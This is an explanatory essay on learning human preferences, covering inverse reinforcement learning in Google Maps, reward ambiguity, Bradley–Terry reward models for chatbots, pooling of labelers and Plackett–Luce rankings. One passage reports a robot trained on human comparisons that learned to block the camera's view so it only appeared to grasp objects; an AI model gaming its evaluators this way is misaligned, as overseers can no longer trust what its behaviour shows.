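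The largest published application is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). It used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from people using the app's navigation during a two-week period. The road network had 200 million states, the largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and training the final version took 1.4 GPU-years. The researchers compared their method with Google's existing approach, which chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of car trips that exactly matched the predicted route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could study only in a smaller region, the relative gain was 24%.

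Results from nine metropolitan areas show which parts of the model mattered.

| Reward used to predict car trips | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time alone | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| A learned adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Adjustments for every segment plus a neural network | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from adjusting individual road segments. These adjustments capture where people drive but not what they like about those roads, so they can't transfer to a city the model has never covered.

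The choice of response model mattered much less. The most accurate one assumes that drivers consider many possible routes for the next ten steps and follow the best route after that. With the richest reward, it matched 50.3% of trips, compared with 50.1% for the maximum-entropy model and 49.9% for the turn-by-turn model. Predictive accuracy therefore helps little in deciding which account of drivers' planning is true. Google's earlier advice also influenced the trips, since people using navigation see a suggested route and some will have followed it without much thought.

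In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private property because of a large gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Drivers used the road regularly, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment and began to send others along it. In Spokane, the map wrongly marked a stretch with flexible posts as open to traffic, and the model learned a large negative reward for it. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) presents the Nottingham case as a success, and the route suggestion was a good one. But the reward only corrects a mistake in the map, and there is no reason to think that drivers enjoy passing the gate. If someone locked the gate, the reward would still favor that road until someone retrained the model or corrected the map.

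Tran and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, still use the Google Maps study as their example of IRL at industrial scale. Other researchers have focused on richer models. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes a 2023 method that learns context-dependent rewards and a 2024 model, RoutesFormer, that improves predictions by using longer stretches of a trip. These are advances in prediction, but a model can predict a driver's route well even if its reward is wrong about what the driver wants.

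### Different rewards, same routes

The simplest problem, which Ng and Russell noticed in 2000, is that a reward of zero at every step makes all routes equally good and any behavior optimal. A zero reward therefore fits every possible record, just as a utility function that is the same for every basket fits any purchases. Under the maximum-entropy model, the data can rule out a zero reward, because drivers would then take all routes equally often, and they don't.

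Other ambiguities survive even when drivers follow the maximum-entropy model exactly. One is *potential shaping*. Give each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. On short trips we can set γ to 1. Suppose a commuter can drive to work through the city center, with rewards of −4 and −4 for the two halves of the trip, or around it, with rewards of −5 and −5. Now give the center a potential of 3 and everywhere else 0. The rewards for driving through the center become −1 and −7. They appear to describe someone who dislikes leaving the center far more than entering it, but they still add up to −8, and the other route still adds up to −10. The commuter's behavior would be exactly the same.

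Records of trips to many destinations don't remove this ambiguity. For any start and end point, shaping changes the total reward of every route by the same amount, so the routes' probabilities stay the same. A model with a separate reward value for every step can express the shaped reward, but a model that uses only a few features, such as road type and kind of turn, often can't.

Another ambiguity arises when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose a driver turns toward a drawbridge that is up 10% of the time. The turn might have a reward of −2 whatever happens, or −1 if the bridge is down and −11 if it is up. Both average −2, so both produce the same behavior. If the bridge starts being up half the time, the uneven reward's average falls to −6, and a driver with that reward may choose another road, while a driver with the constant reward keeps the same route.

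Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these two ambiguities are the only ones if drivers exactly follow either the turn-by-turn model or a version of the maximum-entropy model, and the observer knows how noisy their choices are. If drivers always choose optimally, the ambiguity is greater, because the observer learns which routes are best but usually not how the others compare.

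For the noisy models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Every reward that fits the behavior ranks all possible ways of driving in the same order, so an AI system can use any of them to give advice on the same roads. But Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the transition rule, however small, previously indistinguishable rewards can be the maximum distance apart, 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is based on how much someone could lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other. The drawbridge is a mild example, and the divergence would be worse if the two outcomes differed more.

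### The driver who takes the longer road

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how drivers choose routes given their rewards. Suppose the observer doesn't know this, and sees a woman take a long road to work every day when she could take a short one. At least four explanations fit her behavior.

| Account | Reward for short road | Reward for long road | How she chooses | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
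| She likes the long road | 0 | 1 | Takes the road with the higher reward | Keep to the long road |
| She hates it and plans perfectly badly | 1 | 0 | Takes the road with the lower reward | Take the short road |
| She thinks the short road is closed | 1 | 0 | Takes the best road she believes is open | The short road is open |
| She drives by habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the long road whatever the rewards | Either road will do |

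Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward into behavior a planner. A planner is a response model that can include false beliefs and systematic mistakes. They show that for any behavior and any reward, some planner connects the two, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior. As a result, if an AI system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward compatible with the person's behavior makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

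Mistaken beliefs are an ordinary problem, even if the perfectly bad planner may seem far-fetched. An observer who assumes that the woman knows the short road is open will conclude that she likes the long one, and may then recommend long roads to her elsewhere. Tran and colleagues discuss a traveler who avoids a toll road. The detour might reflect sensitivity to price, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, congestion caused by other drivers or a gap in the GPS record. A sufficiently flexible reward function can represent any of these as a preference. The same error can occur in models of people's daily schedules, where an apparent taste for staying home may reflect childcare.

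Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about which options a person was choosing from can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. An observer of traffic could make this kind of mistake, because they can see which roads are on the map but not which ones the driver considered.

### Simplicity, more environments and knowledge of error

Preferring simple explanations does little to help a learner choose between a good planner who likes the long road and a perfectly bad planner who hates it, although the two explanations lead to opposite advice. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program only has to reverse two signs to turn the good planner into the bad one, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

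A preference for simplicity can even favor bad explanations. One of the shortest is that the person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and always succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation needs extra information to specify her biases in detail. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

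Preferring simpler rewards is more useful once the planner is fixed. The Google Maps model penalized adjustments to individual road segments, which kept it from changing a segment's reward without enough evidence from drivers. This penalty helps choose between rewards, but it doesn't help distinguish an unusual preference from a mistaken belief.

Observing the woman in other environments can help distinguish some of the explanations. If she switches to the short road after passing a sign that says it is open, she probably avoided it because of a mistaken belief. If the long road becomes twice as long and she still takes it, habit becomes more plausible, although she might just like the road very much. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that if someone always acts optimally, watching them under every possible transition rule would determine their reward up to its scale and an added constant. Cao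 and colleagues found in 2021 that observing people in several environments also reduces the ambiguity if they follow the maximum-entropy model.

However many environments we observe, we cannot distinguish a good planner from a perfectly bad one with the opposite reward, because maximizing R and minimizing −R give the same action on every road. Ruling out the bad planner requires an assumption about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption because behavior alone cannot establish it. It is easy to assume that commuters don't systematically seek out what they hate, but harder to say how far someone scrolling through social media at midnight is acting against their own preferences.

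More detailed knowledge of human error can narrow the possibilities further. Researchers have built response models in which people are averse to risk, or discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which an inaccurate response model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes adding such detail by hand from learning the response model from data. Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in 2019 and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

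Some errors in the response model matter much more than others. Skalse and Abate proved that misjudging how noisy people are does no harm under either standard noisy model, because it changes only the scale of the reward. But even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition rule can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one by their measure, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

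Potential shaping helps explain why. A shaped reward built for a discount factor of 0.98 is harmless only for someone who discounts at 0.98. If the driver's true factor is 0.99, a place with a potential of 1,000 gets an unintended penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 each time she reaches it, which could outweigh everything she cares about. This worst case depends on allowing very large potentials. A model with modest weights on a few road features would leave much less room for such errors.

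Small errors in the record of behavior can also reverse the inferred reward, but Skalse and Abate prove this using people who barely care which option they get. If a driver takes one of two roads 50.1% of the time, a slight error could change the recorded figure to 49.9% and reverse the apparent preference. Skalse and Abate expect rewards this close to zero to be rare and suggest excluding them from the analysis.

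Most studies test an inferred reward by predicting held-out trips on the same road network, but a reward that reflects a false belief or an error in the map can easily pass that test. A better test is to predict, without retraining, which routes people take after a city introduces a toll or closes a bridge. A reward that captures a stable preference should be able to do this. Tran and colleagues found only limited evidence from such tests.

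## Comparing two chatbot answers: from win rates to scores

A driver can show an observer which routes she likes, but nobody can demonstrate a backflip to a simulated one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught the robot to do one by asking a person to compare clips of its movements. The person watched two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip. They could also call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs the person couldn't compare. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these judgments, and the robot practiced to earn more of that reward while the person kept judging new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could flip, land upright and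 do it again.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip than training on human comparisons did. They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. But the comparisons recorded only what looked right. Another robot, meant to grasp objects, instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping.

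Developers train chatbots in much the same way, with written answers in place of clips. The reward model is normally a Bradley–Terry model, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how people choose. The website LM Arena ranks chatbots by having visitors compare anonymous answers from two of them.

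### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each answer a score u, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% win rate, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, each gap is 1. The gaps add up to 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

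To fit the scores, training minimizes a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

−ln P(winner beats loser).

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, each win for A adds 0.31 to the loss and each win for B adds 1.31. Widening the gap lowers the first number and raises the second. If A wins 73% of the time, the two effects balance at a gap of 1. In a reward model, a neural network computes the scores from the text of the prompt and the answer, so each judgment also affects the scores of similar answers.

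The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so the number added could be different for each prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 2, the comparisons give no reason to think the poem is the better response.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, trace the formula to a random utility model with Gumbel noise. The noise on each answer is independent and follows a lopsided bell curve with scale 1/β. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so

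P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

A higher β means less noise, and a fitted score gap measures the difference in utility in units of that noise. Gaussian noise gives a slightly different curve. Both versions usually assume that the noise on the two answers is independent and equally large.

### When no scores fit

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. A 70% win rate requires a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, but scores can't drop by 0.85 at each step from A to B to C and back to A. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people were indifferent.

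Data can also fail to fit the model when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. The order is clear, but under the model the first two rates imply that A should beat C 88% of the time.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if one can assign each answer a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

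(how often A beats B) / (how often B beats A) = h(A) / h(B).

The score of an answer is then ln h. If we multiply these odds around any loop of answers, the h's cancel and leave 1. The product is (7/3)³, or about 12.7, in the 70% cycle and about 2.5 in the example without a cycle. Neither is 1, so no set of scores fits either example.

Pukdee and colleagues connect this condition to the way a data set is made. Suppose that, for each prompt, a developer draws the winning answer from one source and the losing answer from another, independently of each other. Bradley–Terry scores then always fit, and an answer's score is

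ln(p₊ / p₋),

where p₊ is the probability that the winning source produces the answer and p₋ is the probability that the losing source does. If a strong chatbot writes the winners and a weak one writes the losers, the reward model learns which chatbot probably wrote an answer. That may be a good guide to quality, but a verbal habit of the strong chatbot would raise the score too. Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry scores fit, independent draws of this kind could have produced the same win rates, even if the real data came about in some other way.

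Two answers aren't independent when one is an edit of the other. If someone writes the winner by correcting one word of the loser, we can infer almost all of the loser from the winner. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model for such data.

Training produces scores even if the condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry win rates closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For the real win rates of 73%, 73% and 75%, equal numbers of comparisons lead to predictions of 67%, 67% and 81%. If the comparison of A with C is ten times as common as the others, the predictions become 64%, 64% and 76%, and the fitted gap between A and B falls from 0.72 to 0.57, even if the real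 win rates stay the same.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when they had altered the win rates so that no scores could fit them.

Even when scores exist, the data may not be enough to determine them. If labelers compare A only with B, and C only with D, the comparisons don't show how A would do against C. Pukdee and colleagues call the missing property connectivity. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them all on comparisons from one of these sets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with those labels on 82.2% of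 the test comparisons, and one trained on SHP agreed on 78.4%. Models trained on two sets that emphasize safety agreed on 74.8% and 74.0%. The safety sets produced larger score gaps than SHP did, but they were less well connected to the test comparisons.

### A spelling fix and a medical correction

Suppose a chatbot's answer gives the right dose of a painkiller but misspells a word. Nearly every labeler will prefer a version with the spelling fixed. Nearly all labelers who know the right dose will also prefer the correct answer to one that recommends ten times as much, an error that could kill someone. If both improvements win 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives both a score gap of 4.6. A chatbot that maximized these scores would treat fixing the word and fixing the dose as equally valuable.

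The win rate depends on the size of the utility gap relative to the noise, and the noise is unusually small when two answers are nearly identical. A labeler who dislikes the tone of one answer will dislike it just as much in the other, so the two reactions cancel out and a tiny difference can decide the choice every time. This violates the assumption of independent noise, so the fitted gap is too large.

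Very high win rates also give poor estimates of the gap. If A wins all of 20 comparisons with B, and no other comparisons constrain their scores, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Developers can add a penalty for large scores, but then the penalty largely determines the gap. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, a 90% win rate implies a gap of 2.8, compared with 2.2 under the plain model.

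The time people take to answer could provide some of the missing information, since they tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence accumulates along a random path, which drifts toward the better option at a speed v equal to the utility difference. The person chooses when the path reaches a boundary, at b for one option or −b for the other. If we ignore the time, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with a win rate of

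1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

The average time to decide is (b/v) · tanh(bv). With b = 1, raising the utility difference from 2 to 4 increases the win rate from 98.2% to 99.97%, a change that would take many comparisons to detect. But it cuts the average time roughly in half, from 0.48 to 0.25 units. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) shows that, under this model, estimates based on both choices and times converge quickly, at a rate of 1/n for n comparisons.

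A good deal of evidence links faster choices to stronger preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, cites studies in which people judged how strongly others felt from how long those people took to choose. But response time also depends on how long the answers take to check, as the painkiller example shows. A misspelled word is easy to spot, while checking a dose takes careful reading and some medical knowledge. If labelers took two seconds over the spelling and a minute over the dose, they would appear from their response times to care more about spelling. Researchers can extend the drift-diffusion model to include reading time, but they would need to separate it from the time spent deciding.

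### One score for many labelers

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons pooled from many anonymous labelers, and the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreements as noise around a shared utility function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when labelers actually have different preferences and all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average win rate of each answer against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

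The reason lies in how the loss behaves at its minimum. For each answer A, the predicted win rates against all other answers must add up to the observed win rates:

Σ P(A beats X) = Σ (observed rate at which A beats X).

A higher score for A raises the left side, so an answer with a higher observed total must have a higher score. This holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model fits the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and 10 for the other 20%, while leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. The average utility of mentioning it is 1.2, so mentioning it is better on average. But the answer that mentions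 the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.4 lower than the score of the answer that leaves it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores can be wrong even when the majority agrees with the average utilities. Here is a small example in which everyone answers without error.

| Answer | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 40% of people | Average utility | Average win rate |
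|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average utility and beats both other answers 60% of the time. But B gets the highest fitted score, because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer removes C from the data, A gets the highest score instead. The chatbot can therefore learn to give a different answer depending on whether the data include an answer that nobody considers best.

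Pooling is less of a problem when differences between people resemble random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if these differences are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by average utility. Borda count differs from average utility mainly in giving less weight to extreme utilities. That hurts the low-income students, but it could also prevent a few people with extreme tastes from determining the outcome.

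How decisively people choose also affects how much weight they get. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyzes a model in which pooled training weights each person's utilities by the variance of their choices. For a single pair, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks A. It is 0.25 for someone who picks A half the time and about 0.05 for someone who picks A 95% of the time, so the undecided person gets about five times the weight.

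Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set from Anthropic to test the effect of pooling. Labelers had picked the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, without indicating which question the labelers had answered. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness, 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

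They also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the labels conflict. When they compared answers by the low end of the range, the best of these models ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. It was 66.2% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the combined data.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping several reward functions instead of one. If 70% of labelers prefer A to B, then functions carrying 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They prove that a small set of functions can approximately meet this condition for a whole population. But the functions need not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same win rates.

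### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the outcome of pooling, as in the Pell Grant example, can get. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. They define a training method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

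If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. At β = 5, it is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that 20% of people assign a special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80% assign the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time. Together they choose it about half the time, and all the other answers also split evenly with one another. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the win rates are all essentially 50%. A method that sees only anonymous single comparisons can't find the special answer except by luck, however many people take part.

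RLHF does worse than this minimum. When training is free to pick any answer, RLHF picks the one with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is then at least about β for large β, and at most on the order of β². Alipour and Goyal lowered the upper bound to about β. At β = 5, RLHF is therefore guaranteed about a fifth of the best average utility, while the best possible guarantee is about two fifths. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, and it achieves the better guarantee.

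In practice, developers also keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, which can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers. Most comparisons involve a popular answer C, so the scores fit those comparisons well and the rare comparisons between A and B badly. The original model hardly ever gives answer C, and the constraint prevents training from changing that. The result then depends on the scores for A and B, which are in the wrong order, so training favors the one with far lower average utility. If developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain correlated ways, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in all these cases.

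These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility any real chatbot has lost. Some people can also be badly off even when the average is guaranteed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to subgroups, and seeks one that covers many overlapping groups at once.

Response times can help overcome the limit. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, designed so that the expected result equals the person's utility difference. Averaging these results gives the average utility difference for the population, even if every labeler is anonymous and answers only once. They tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between earlier and later payments. It did as well as a version that was given the decision boundary, the strength of evidence a person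 requires before deciding, in advance. The estimate based on choices alone stayed wrong even with more data. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and standard data sets for training chatbots don't yet include response times.

Developers could also ask each person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show how many repetitions it takes to rank chatbots by average utility. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two chatbots, the number needed grows in proportion to ln(1/Δ), so reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. The obvious method, which fits a utility gap for each person and then averages the gaps, needs on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, so the same reduction multiplies the number by a hundred. This method restricts the fitted gaps to the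 possible range, which biases the most extreme ones toward zero, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias.

LM Arena's data are far from meeting this requirement. Its January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Aiyer and Shao also assume that each repetition is an independent draw from the same Bradley–Terry model. A person who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which adds no information, and someone who has changed their mind no longer has the same utilities.

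### People who change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), tested how stable people's moral choices are. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and years of life a transplant would add. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats.

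The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their response to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Responses were most stable when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, and less stable when the advantages were evenly divided. People also changed their responses more often when they weighed more features or took longer to decide.

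Much of this fits a random utility model, in which people with fixed utilities choose more slowly and less consistently when two options are close in utility. But Keswani and colleagues also found signs that people's utilities had changed. They fitted a separate model to each person's responses in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely the models' predictions matched, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

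These changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues measured stability by how often participants repeated their responses and how well their session models agreed, and split participants at the median on each measure. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each person's own responses had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's responses, the difference was 5 points. In the unstable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting responses as more time passed.

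The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so doctors who allocate real kidneys may be more consistent, or may change their minds for other reasons. Even the stable participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should learn from their later responses. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case it should learn from their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

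## Ranking several answers or picking the best few

A labeler who compares two answers reads both and makes one judgment. Ranking a longer list yields more comparisons per answer read. A labeler who ranks nine answers to a prompt has also ordered 36 pairs, which would take 72 readings if they judged each pair separately.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 training prompts. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The labeling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training.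 Dropping them loses some information, because a tie is evidence that two answers have nearly the same utility.

Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of predicting new ones. When a prompt has nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so shuffling repeats the same text up to eight times during training. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model then scores each answer once, and those scores are used to calculate the loss for every pair. This also takes much less computing, because nine answers need nine evaluations instead of at least 36.

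The pairs from one ranking also overlap. If C beats B and B beats A, then C must beat A, so the third pair adds no information. We can measure the overlap in bits, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey. Nine answers form 36 pairs, which could convey 36 bits if the judgments were unrelated. But there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine answers without ties, so a ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits.

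This overlap raises the question of how much weight a long ranking should get. Ouyang and colleagues' formula averages the loss over a prompt's pairs, so a ranking of nine counts as much as a ranking of four. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) instead divides each pair's weight by one less than the number of items, so a ranking of nine counts 2.25 times as much as one of four.

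### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking. It treats the person as choosing the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers,

P(C, then B, then A) = exp(u(C)) / [exp(u(C)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(A))] × exp(u(B)) / [exp(u(B)) + exp(u(A))].

Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. C comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 67%. B then beats A with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The correct order (C, B, A) therefore appears 49% of the time, and the reverse appears 2.4% of the time.

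*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an equivalent process, which adds independent Gumbel noise to each utility once and then sorts the options by the totals. Any two options keep their Bradley–Terry odds, so C ranks above B in 73% of rankings, whether or not A is on the list. Economists use the same model under other names, including "rank-ordered logistic regression" and "exploded logit", both of which appear in the manual for the statistics program Stata.

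### What a shorter answer leaves out

Ranking every answer is hard work, so a developer may ask only for the best answer or the best few. For four answers, the requests compare as follows.

| Request | Possible responses | Most it can convey | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |
| Name the best two in order | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 |
| Name the best two in any order | 6 | 2.6 bits | 4 |
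| Name the best | 4 | 2.0 bits | 3 |

The information a request can yield, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible responses. It reaches that limit only if every response is equally likely in advance. If one of four answers is good and the other three are gibberish, asking for the best one yields almost no information.

Feedback that names only the best few answers leaves out more comparisons as the number of candidates grows. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives m(2k − m − 1)/2 as the number of pairs settled by an ordered list of the best m out of k items. Naming the best three of 20 answers in order settles 54 of the 190 pairs. The other 136 are all among the 17 unlisted answers. The fourth-best answer may have narrowly missed the list and the worst may be dangerous, but the feedback doesn't distinguish between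 them. It also doesn't show whether the listed answers are good, since all 20 could be bad.

Responses from many people can fill some of these gaps, because an answer that one person leaves out may appear on another person's list. But if an answer appears on no list, the data put no lower limit on its utility. The analyst also has to know what people considered. A film missing from someone's ten favorites may be one they disliked or one they never saw, and a Plackett–Luce model that includes unseen films would count both as losses.

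### Red buses and blue buses

The model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative odds of choosing two options don't depend on what else is on offer. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) links this assumption to Luce's choice axiom of 1959. The back road that split around a park showed how the assumption can fail for drivers' routes. In the standard counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus until the city adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. We would expect half to keep driving, but the model predicts that a third will choose each option.

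Rankings make the failure easier to see. Half the commuters rank the car first, followed by the two buses in either order. The other half rank both buses above the car. Nobody ranks the car between the buses, but a Plackett–Luce model with three equal utilities predicts that a third of commuters will.

The damage depends on which data the analyst collects. If commuters report only their first choice, the car gets 50% and each bus 25%, and the model gives the car a utility 0.69 higher than that of either bus. If they rank all three and the analyst splits the rankings into pairs, the car beats each bus half the time, and the model correctly gives all three the same utility. A developer faces the same risk when labelers pick the best of four answers and two are nearly identical. The picks would split between the near-copies and make both look worse than they are.

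Each commuter in this example has a stable preference. The problem comes from pooling people with different tastes, and mixed logit models can avoid it by letting utilities vary from person to person.

### Are the lower ranks reliable?

The formula also assumes that the noise is the same at every step, meaning that people sort the bottom of the list as carefully as the top. Suppose instead that the noise doubles after the first choice. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B would beat A only 62% of the time in the second choice, and the full correct order would appear 41% of the time instead of 49%. An analyst who assumed equal care would conclude that A and B are closer in utility than they are.

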